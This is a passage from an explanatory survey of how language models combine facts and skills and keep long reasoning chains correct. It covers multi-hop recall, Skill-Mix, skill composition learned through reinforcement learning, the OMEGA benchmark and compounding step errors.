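GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures may be too high, because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong and put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%.

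Missing knowledge explains little of the failure. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, yet it did worse than Opus 4 without written steps. Gemini's accuracy fell by a bit over two fifths from two hops to three. The same proportional fall from three hops to four would have left it at about 19%, but it scored lower, as one would expect if it was running out of usable layers. The four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

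The filler result is surprising given the older finding that a row of dots didn't help. Like the dots, filler contains no intermediate results, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, and recent models apparently use them.

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani reported in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often manage four or five hops, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was informal and used 24 prompts, most of them run 20 times on each model. In the simplest question of one group, the model has to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The other questions in the group lengthen this chain by replacing the starting point with a description.

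| **Starting point** | **GPT-6 Astra** | **GPT-5.6 Sol** |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also found it much stronger on chains of lookups.

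Subramani suspects that the reason is Astra's design as a looped transformer. Depth alone is an unlikely explanation, because Astra's longest possible chain of unwritten calculation is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But a looped model has several chances to retrieve a fact stored in an early layer, and the same remedy worked for the small models of Zhang and colleagues. Nobody has tested a version of Astra without the loop, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

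### Facts that no document states

In all of these tests, some text had stated each fact outright. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could work out a fact that no training document states, using hints spread across thousands of documents. They worried that removing dangerous information from training data might not be enough if the model can reconstruct it.

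The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances such as "The geodesic distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". City 50337 was Paris, but the training data never said so. They left out all known cities within 2,000 km, so that the model couldn't identify the hidden city from a close neighbour, and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized. There were five hidden cities, with 5,045 training examples each.

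One distance narrows the location to a circle on the globe, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which point is right, so someone with a map would need very few examples. The model had no map, and at test time it was given no examples and could not reason in writing, but it still named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common local food from options that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

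There were four other tasks:

- **Functions.** The model saw inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as x + 14, each labelled only with a random string of letters. It could write Python definitions for most of the simple ones and could run them backwards, but it had trouble with the more complex ones.
- **Coins.** The model saw individual flips of biased coins. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but their answers differed enough that the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.
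- **Mixture of functions.** Each example came from one of two functions, with no name to attach the knowledge to. The model identified the pair more often than chance, but did poorly.
- **Parity.** The model had to work out hidden zeros and ones from whether sums of them were odd or even. It gave the correct values 80% probability on average.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them, at least when the model couldn't reason in writing. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the model probably makes the inference during training, rather than recalling and combining the examples when asked. On this account, thousands of small adjustments to the weights gradually make "City 50337" behave like another name for Paris.

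This fits with what Balesni and colleagues found. The food question joins a new fact (the city) to an old one (its cuisine), the combination that worked in their experiments. Composing two newly learned functions is more like joining two new facts, and the model beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points on that task, even though the researchers had trained it on compositions of other functions.

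This task is also much easier than what Swanson did with fish oil. Every training example related directly to one of a few hidden facts, while Swanson had to notice two relevant findings among thousands of irrelevant ones. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 would show it where it mattered for safety.

Jan Betley and colleagues later found that models can also describe a behaviour they have been fine-tuned to display. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites this finding and adds that models can use facts from earlier in their training to interpret new examples. These experiments also used purpose-made training data, so they don't show how often models piece together hints from ordinary text.

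### Separating the number of hops from the distance between facts

Two-hop tests are a poor measure of either breadth or depth because they test both at once. When Greenblatt's questions go from two hops to three, the model needs one more dependent lookup and a fact from one more subject. If it fails, either could be the reason.

A better design would vary depth and breadth one at a time. To test depth, researchers could put all the facts in the prompt, so that none is hard to find, and lengthen the chain. To test breadth, they could keep the same facts and a two-hop chain, and change only whether the facts appeared together in the training data. Several studies use one of these two designs.

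*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on chains of fictional facts. Accuracy fell from 81% at two hops to 26% at five, so longer chains are harder even when no fact comes from memory. But the model had enough layers for the task. After the researchers trained a small add-on to one layer, the model scored at least 99% on chains of two to five hops and 88% on six-hop chains, which were not in the add-on's training data.

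Greenblatt ran a similar test, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a table of every possible answer for each hop. With the problem and tables repeated, the model answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It had scored less than 31% on two-hop questions when recalling the facts from memory. Its trouble was therefore mostly in retrieving facts at the right moment, not in following a three-hop chain.

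Another comparison keeps the retrieval much the same but adds a step that depends on the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 correctly added two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 85.7% of the time. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The extra step requires one more fact, but one that these models know well.

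For breadth, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as when a person's friend was born. For the others it gave only single facts. In the most successful version, the results were:

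| | **One hop** | **Two hops** | **Three hops** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People with two-hop statements in training** | 99% | 76% | 1% |
| **People with single facts only** | 82% | 1% | 1% |

The questions in the two-hop column all have the same number of hops, and the difference between rows is still very large. The weaker recall of single facts in the bottom row can't account for it, since at that rate both facts would still be recalled correctly about two thirds of the time.

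But a model that has read a statement like "Zinedine's closest friend was born in 1977" can answer the test question in one hop, from Zinedine to the date. Karmim and colleagues think their models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Balesni's result for facts in the same document has the same weakness. Bringing two facts closer together in training may also remove a hop, which makes it hard to vary breadth without varying depth.

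The invented facts used by Zhang and colleagues give cleaner evidence in this respect, because the tested combinations never appeared in training. The test cases differed only in whether the second fact had been the second hop of some other combination in training. Accuracy was nearly perfect when it had and nearly zero when it had not. So, at least in small models without loops, a fact can be hard to combine even when the chain is only two hops long and the model knows both facts.

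## Combining skills and methods that were learned separately

Combining skills or methods is harder to test than joining facts. Researchers can invent a fact and control where a model is exposed to it. But a skill such as using a metaphor appears in many forms, so nobody can search a corpus for every text that combines it with another skill. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) addressed this by choosing skills at random and estimating how many of the combinations a corpus could contain.

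### The counting argument

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from a list of 100. A large training corpus has tens of billions of sentences, or hundreds for every set of five, so the number of sets alone isn't enough to conclude that a model hasn't read an example of each. That conclusion holds only because the skills are also rare.

Yu and colleagues used 101 skills that Wikipedia describes and 100 unusual topics, such as beekeeping. Each task combined k random skills with one topic. To find out how rare the ingredients are, they sampled three-sentence passages from RedPajama, an open training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, and had GPT-4 judge whether a given skill or topic was present. Leaving out the 17 commonest skills, they estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If all of these occur independently, the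 average number of passages per combination is at most

0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50 billion

For four skills this is 4.7, so a model may well have read an example. For five skills it is 0.07, and for six it is 0.001. So at most 7% of the five-skill combinations can have an example in the corpus, and a model that succeeds on more than 7% of them must be producing some combinations it never read.

### Scores and objections

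The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, must use all k skills in k − 1 sentences, and may revise its answer once. One task required self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is mostly true to a single case) in a text about duelling. In GPT-4's answer, a duellist calls the fight a "dance with steel", is as certain of winning as of objects falling, claims to be nimble like most renowned duellists, and says that only uneven ground could cause a defeat. Yu and colleagues tried some four-skill tasks themselves and took over seven minutes per task on average.

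A grading model then awards one point per skill and one each for topic, sense and length. The table shows the share of combinations that got full marks from GPT-4. The stricter version leaves out the common skills and gives no credit for a skill the text mentions by name.

| **Number of skills** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **6** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
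| **GPT-4, stricter** | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| **GPT-3.5-turbo** | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| **GPT-3.5-turbo, stricter** | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| **LLaMA-2-70B** | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

GPT-4 scored 12% on five skills, above the 7% limit, so some of its successes must have been new combinations. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, and with a corpus of 2 trillion tokens the limit rises to 11%, barely below GPT-4's score. The result for six skills is much stronger evidence, because a corpus would have to be about 80 times the size of RedPajama to explain it.

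The independence assumption is a bigger worry. Yu and colleagues could check it only for pairs of skills, and some skills surely cluster in certain kinds of writing. The stricter percentages also rest on few cases. If the researchers dropped the affected combinations from their original 100, about 40 sets of five and 30 sets of six remained, so 12% of the sets of five is about five successes and 8% of the sets of six is about three. A combination also counted as solved if any of three attempts got full marks, so repeated attempts raised the scores a little.

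The scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B gave itself full marks on 47% of three-skill tasks, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 2%. GPT-4 also graded its own work, but this probably didn't matter much, since LLaMA-2 gave GPT-4 27% on six-skill tasks, close to the 29% GPT-4 gave itself. Human grades aren't a definitive standard either, because five language researchers who graded the same answers differed from one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

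Even if we accept its results, Skill-Mix tests only part of breadth, because the prompt tells the model which skills to combine. Swanson had to notice for himself which two findings belonged together.

### Why scale might help

Skill-Mix grew partly out of a theory. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out to explain why larger models get better at combining skills, without analysing how training works. They make three main assumptions:

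- Understanding any passage takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list.
- Multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and a model's errors on them closely follow its excess loss. This is the part of its prediction error that comes from its own shortcomings, not from the unpredictability of language.
- Excess loss follows a scaling law. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it roughly halves.

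A model that fails on few passages might still fail on nearly all the passages that need one particular skill. Arora and Goyal prove that this can't be true of many skills at once. Because passages draw their skills at random, any small set of failures has to be spread fairly thinly over most of the skills. The rest of the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a model fails on 10% of passages, which guarantees some level of competence on most single skills.
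2. The developers scale it up tenfold, and it now fails on 5%.
3. Glue the passages together at random in twos. At most 10% of the double passages contain a failure.
4. A double passage needs twice as many skills, which we can group into random pairs. The pairs now stand in the same relation to double passages as single skills did to single passages, so the original guarantee holds for pairs.

Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for sets of four. There are far more of these sets than passages in the training data, so a model that is competent on even a tenth of them must have learned combinations that do not appear in that data.

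Step 4 is less impressive than it looks, because one skill in a pair can belong to the first half of a double passage and the other to the second. Part of what the theorem counts as combining skills is therefore just doing two unrelated things correctly. The theory also assumes generalization, since the scaling law already describes the loss on unseen text. And real skills depend on one another. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), advanced skills require simpler ones, and a model learns to compose skills only after reading enough texts in which pairs of them occur together.

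The Skill-Mix scores loosely fit the theory. With two skills, the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 5%, 22% and 28%. With three skills, the 13-billion model scored 5% and the 70-billion model only 2%.

### Learning to combine from examples

Models can also get better at combining skills without an increase in scale. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 texts in which GPT-4 successfully used one, two or three skills. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of other kinds of skills, such as logic and reasoning about other minds, which had appeared only one at a time in this training. As a control, they trained copies of the models on the single-skill texts alone.

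| **Held-out skills to combine** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-2-13B, before** | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| **After single-skill texts** | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| **After texts with up to three skills** | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| **Mistral-7B, before** | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| **After single-skill texts** | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| **After texts with up to three skills** | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

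Training on the single-skill texts nearly doubled LLaMA's score on individual skills, from 46% to 87%, but barely raised its score on sets of three. Training on examples that combined skills did raise it, and the improvement carried over to new skills and to larger sets than any in the training data. Zhao and colleagues call this learning a "meta-skill". Because GPT-4 had both written the training texts and graded the results, they repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus on a mixture of all the skills. LLaMA's score on sets of three still rose from 7% to 57%.

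Some of this may be the ability to fit several devices into a couple of sentences, which is narrower than a general ability to combine skills. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out skills are still closely related to the training skills.

### Does reinforcement learning teach composition?

Zhao's models had a stronger model to imitate. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether a model can learn to combine skills using only its own attempts. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 functions that transform strings of letters, each under a meaningless name such as func_16. If one function removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, applying both turns "balloon" into "balon" and then "nolab". The model could write out its reasoning, but it had to remember what each function did.

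In a second stage, the researchers trained copies of this model in different ways. Rejection fine-tuning has a model attempt problems and then imitate its own correct attempts. Reinforcement learning also makes unsuccessful attempts less likely. The test problems used functions that the second stage had left out.

| **Second stage of training** | **Two functions** | **Three functions** |
|---|---|---|
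| **Reinforcement learning on single functions** | under 25% | near 0% |
| **Rejection fine-tuning on pairs** | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| **Reinforcement learning on pairs** | 64% | 27% |

The model in the last row also solved about 15% of four-function problems, although it was trained only on pairs of functions. It never ignored a function, and when it failed, it had usually got a single function wrong. The other models failed mostly by ignoring one of the functions or combining them incorrectly.

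Yuan and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find with enough attempts. On one- and two-function problems, extra attempts narrowed the gap between the first-stage model and a model trained with reinforcement learning on singles and pairs. On five-function problems, the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than raise the odds of solutions the first-stage model could already find, at least at budgets of that size. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found much the same in a small transformer whose pretraining data they fully controlled. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more samples,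 while rejection fine-tuning helped at first but then levelled off.

The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on combined string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, although the model had practised only the basic Countdown skills. The same training did not improve a model that lacked those basic skills.

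Adding a function, like adding a hop, tests breadth and depth at once, and string functions are not very distant from one another. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) partly separates breadth from depth. In Countdown, (a + b) × (c − d) and a + b × (c − d) use the same four numbers, but the first has two halves that can be computed independently, while the second is a chain of three steps. Models trained with reinforcement learning mastered balanced expressions like the first before deep ones like the second. So how the parts depend on one another matters, as well as how many there are.

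### When there is nothing to reward

Later experiments show the limits of Yuan's result. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems through reinforcement learning, but only if their earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without those, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the models had all the separate skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model that went straight to chains of five string operations never produced a correct answer, and so never earned a reward, even with twice as many attempts. A short round of supervised training on combined examples fixed this, although only 77% of the answers in those examples were correct.

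These results can be reconciled. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a combination only if the model sometimes produces it by chance. Yuan's model could already solve some pairs, so the training had correct solutions to reward. Zhao's small models could succeed by imitation because GPT-4 supplied good combinations, whereas rejection fine-tuning could copy only the model's own early successes. This is an interpretation, since no single experiment has compared all these conditions.

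The studies agree that practising skills one at a time isn't enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but not the other way round. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that combined training helps in mathematics too, using problems chained so that the answer to one became part of the next. After training on chains of two, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three was 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

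### OMEGA: harder problems, combined methods and new methods

Feeding one answer into the next problem is a simple kind of combination. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built a mathematics benchmark that asks for more. Its 40 problem generators let the researchers train a model on one kind of problem and test it in three ways:

- **Harder instances of the same method.** The model trains on counting rectangles in an octagon and has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
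- **A combination of methods.** It trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, on finding the roots of polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.
- **A new method.** It trains on counting words by listing cases. The test asks how many words of length n it can make from three letters with n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases gets out of hand, but there are 3ⁿ words if copies are unlimited, and only three of those use one letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

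Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test.

| **Test** | **Change in accuracy after training** |
|---|---|
| **Harder instances** | +53 points on logic puzzles, +8 on geometry |
| **Combined methods** | Mostly 0 to +6 points; none for common divisors with polynomial roots |
| **New method** | Accuracy often stayed at 0%; the best change was +10 points and the worst −30 |

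Training greatly improved the separate skills, with accuracy on rotating polygons rising nearly 70 points from 13%, but it barely helped the model combine them. The 30-point loss came on matrix problems where the model had scored 70% before training, so practice had entrenched a method that no longer suited the problem. The 10-point gain came only from variants that the old method could still handle, so it didn't reflect a new idea.

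Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini), but only on problems of increasing difficulty. All four had near-perfect scores on the easiest problems and fell towards zero as the problems got harder. On the hardest level of one counting task, they failed even with dozens of attempts. Arithmetic errors explained only part of the failures. As matrix problems got harder, R1 devoted less of its reasoning to calculation (from about 65% to under 40%) and more to guessing the answer. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to the end of 2026, though the distinction between the three tests remains more useful.

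The results of OMEGA and Yuan's experiment seem to conflict on whether reinforcement learning teaches composition. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since OMEGA's models were trained on each skill alone, as was the string model that failed. But the tasks also differ. Applying one string function after another leaves both functions unchanged, while the polynomial problem requires the solver to apply the idea of a common divisor to a new kind of object. Nobody has yet shown that training on pairs of skills would be enough to teach this.

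### What counts as distant?

Swanson's example suggests that combinations should get harder as their parts get further apart. Zhao's results allow a rough check. If it is harder to join a rhetorical skill to a logical one than to join two of the same kind, models should do worse on sets drawn from all 101 skills than on sets drawn from one half of the list. After training, LLaMA got 51% on pairs from the literary and rhetorical half, 78% on pairs from the other half, and 65% on pairs from the whole list, almost exactly the average. Mistral did better than its average. Categories in a list of skills may simply be a bad measure of distance, but there is no agreed better one. The usual candidates each leave something out:

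| **Measure** | **Treats as distant** | **Misses** |
|---|---|---|
| **Co-occurrence** | Terms or skills that rarely appear in the same text | Connections made in other words, and texts that mention two things without connecting them |
| **Citation distance** | Fields whose papers rarely cite each other, or sources that papers rarely cite together | Borrowing that nobody cites, and unmade connections within one field |
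| **Embedding distance** | Texts that a model represents by very different lists of numbers (embeddings) | Unconnected findings in similar language |

Fish oil and Raynaud's disease were far apart by the first two measures. They might look close by the third, since both literatures are medical and discuss the thickness of blood. Embeddings are also sensitive to style. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) points out that a change in the language of abstracts may reflect new ideas, new ways of presenting old ones, or both, which is a particular problem now that authors write with language models.

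None of these measures shows whether a combination is good. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) asked people and models to borrow features from one thing to improve another. An octopus led both to original ideas for a car, while a sofa led to dull ideas for a sneaker, mostly about cushioning. The pairings that worked for people tended to work for models too, with a correlation of 0.44. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economic model of research and development, distant combinations fail more often but bring more radical innovations when they succeed.

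Things that are distant for people may also be close for a model, or the reverse. In the small models of the previous section, a fact was hard to combine with others if it had never served as a second hop in training, whatever its subject. The most relevant measure of distance would be how often a model's training data connect two things, but outsiders can't check that for leading models.

### Models propose plenty of connections

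If anything, models connect separate work too often when they suggest research ideas. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and worked out which four to eight earlier papers had probably inspired each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out to bridge separate literatures or methods, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The proposed method relied on synthesis or unification in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas, compared with 5% of the human ones.

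The comparison isn't quite fair. The prompt asked for gaps across several papers, which encourages ideas that connect them, and the human ideas are ones that were published, while the models' ideas are first attempts. The papers in each prompt were also closely related, so most of the connections were between similar work. Still, the difference is large and appeared in every model. It counts against the explanation that models fail to make discoveries because they don't think to connect ideas, at least when they are given the ideas to connect.

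It is harder to establish whether the connections are worth making. The model that classified the ideas flagged hardly any as superficial combinations, except among those from two small Qwen models, where it flagged 14% and 21%. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) describes a system that deliberately recombines concepts and methods over several rounds of search. Its ideas in language processing scored between the rejected and the accepted submissions to a leading machine learning conference. That result is respectable, but the scores measure how good an idea looks before it is tested. Swanson's idea looked good too, and three years passed before anyone reported a trial.

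## Keeping a long chain of steps correct

Swanson's argument about fish oil had only two steps. In a chain of several hundred, a model capable of every step can still reach a wrong answer, because a single error may invalidate the steps that follow.

### How errors compound

Step accuracy, written p, is the probability that a model carries out a single step correctly. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent of one another, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The first two steps are then both right with probability p × p, and all n steps are right with probability

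p^n

If we set this equal to one half and take logarithms, we get the length at which the chain has an even chance of success:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of about 69 steps has an even chance of being entirely correct. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. The length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete chains ten times as long with the same odds.

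*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets a model finish chains ten times as long. Even at 99.9% step accuracy, though, anyone who needs a 99% chance of avoiding all errors is limited to chains of about ten steps.

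### What correction and correlated errors change

The formula treats the first mistake as fatal. Now let e be the chance of a mistake at each step, and c the chance that a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track at the next step. If the chain is right with probability s, then after one more step it is right with probability

(1 − e)s + c(1 − s)

If a correct chain goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong one is corrected with probability c, the chance that the chain is correct settles at c / (c + e) over many steps. If e is 1% and c is 5%, that chance is about 83%, whether the chain has 100 steps or 10,000. Without correction, it would be 37% at 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 steps.

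Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) derived a limit of this form in *Faith and Fate*. They took c to be the chance of landing on the right value by luck, which is tiny, and concluded that long chains almost always fail. A model that rereads and checks its work can have a much larger c if it can notice and reverse its mistakes. Checking each step before moving on also helps. If the model catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten, an error rate of 1% becomes 0.1%, and the chain can again be ten times as long.

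Errors aren't independent either, because some problems are harder for a model than others. Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half of all problems and 90% on the other half. On chains of 69 steps, it succeeds 47% of the time, about as often as a model with 99% accuracy on every problem. On chains of 693 steps, it succeeds 25% of the time, while the uniform model succeeds 0.1% of the time. Correlated errors can therefore make long chains succeed more often than the formula predicts, but nearly all the successes come from the easier half of the problems. On the harder half, the model has almost no chance, even if it tries again.

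### Faith and Fate

Dziri and colleagues tested how well 2023 models handled longer computations in multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. They represented each task as a computation graph, where each intermediate result is a point with arrows leading to it from the results it depends on. The graph's depth is the length of its longest path, as in a circuit.

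ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

To explain this, Dziri and colleagues counted how often pieces of each test computation had appeared in the training data, and found that the pieces were much more common for problems the model got right. They concluded that the models match fragments they have seen instead of learning the procedure. As further evidence, when a model got the right answer to a four-digit by two-digit multiplication, its written working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time.

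The faulty working is good evidence that the models didn't always get their answers from the steps they wrote. The count of fragments is weaker evidence, because common fragments may also be easier. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle express all three tasks, so the failures don't show that the tasks were too deep for a transformer. The models lacked a reliable procedure. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps usually outnumbered new ones, as one would expect if errors compound and nothing corrects them.

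### The Illusion of Thinking

Reasoning models can check their work, so they might be expected to do better. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

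"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with counterparts that don't use long reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly well below their token limits. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help.

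Critics raised two main objections. The first was that the full answers were too long for the models' token limits. The Claude and DeepSeek models were limited to 64,000 tokens, and at roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for 13 discs would already exceed that. But Claude's attempted solutions were almost always wrong from eight discs up, where a complete answer takes only 255 moves, so the limit can't explain those failures. The second objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. A boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under these rules, so failures at that size don't count against a model.

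Compounding errors offer a simpler explanation for the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant step accuracy produces a steep drop. Here is what the formula gives for a step accuracy of 99.5%:

| **Discs** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moves** | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| **Chance of no error** | 86% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

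Sinha and colleagues infer that the models have the right plan, because the models follow it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. This interpretation doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, which looks more like stopping the attempt early.

The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of depth in the strict sense. A known formula gives any move in the shortest solution from its position in the list, so a solver could work out all the moves at the same time. The models went through them in order, and the puzzle mostly tested whether they could avoid mistakes over many steps.

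*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models on all the puzzle tasks in the paper's test suite, even without writing out any reasoning. These puzzles differ from the ones on which models collapsed in 2025, but the result suggests that the collapse was not a permanent limit.

### When the plan and the facts are supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure only how well models carry out steps. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to decide what to do next, so the task hardly involves breadth.

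The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly for many turns, but not when they had to do both and keep a running total. Larger models lasted longer, so size improves reliability as well as knowledge.

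Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that its earlier totals were either correct or incorrect. Even when all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had become longer. Accuracy was lower still when the history contained more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too made more errors when earlier totals were wrong.

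This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, makes a model less accurate after a mistake and so less likely to recover, which lowers c in the formula above. It can't explain the first mistake in a run, because no errors come before it. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of failures by AI agents and judged that about 48% of those in a simulated household, 33% of those in an online shop and 20% of those on a test for general assistants looked like self-conditioning.

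The Qwen3 models didn't show the effect when they could think before answering, even if every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have approached each turn afresh because their earlier thinking no longer appeared in the conversation. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't think, which fits this second explanation.

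In another test, the model received a whole list of words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried could handle more than six words. With it, the differences were large. The last column gives the step accuracy that the compounding formula would require:

| **Model** | **Longest list** | **Implied step accuracy** |
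|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 432 | 99.95% |
| **Grok 4** | 384 | 99.94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 sustained a chain 18 times as long as Gemini's, though their accuracy per step differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. A test of single steps would barely have shown a difference between them.

Adding up a long list doesn't require a deep computation, since the numbers can be added in pairs. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with products of 2 × 2 matrices. Theorists believe that no circuit with a fixed number of levels can compute these products for chains of every length. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they managed much longer chains with it. The overall pattern was the same as for sums, so it doesn't seem to depend on the shortcut of adding in pairs.

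### Separating proof depth from the length of the text

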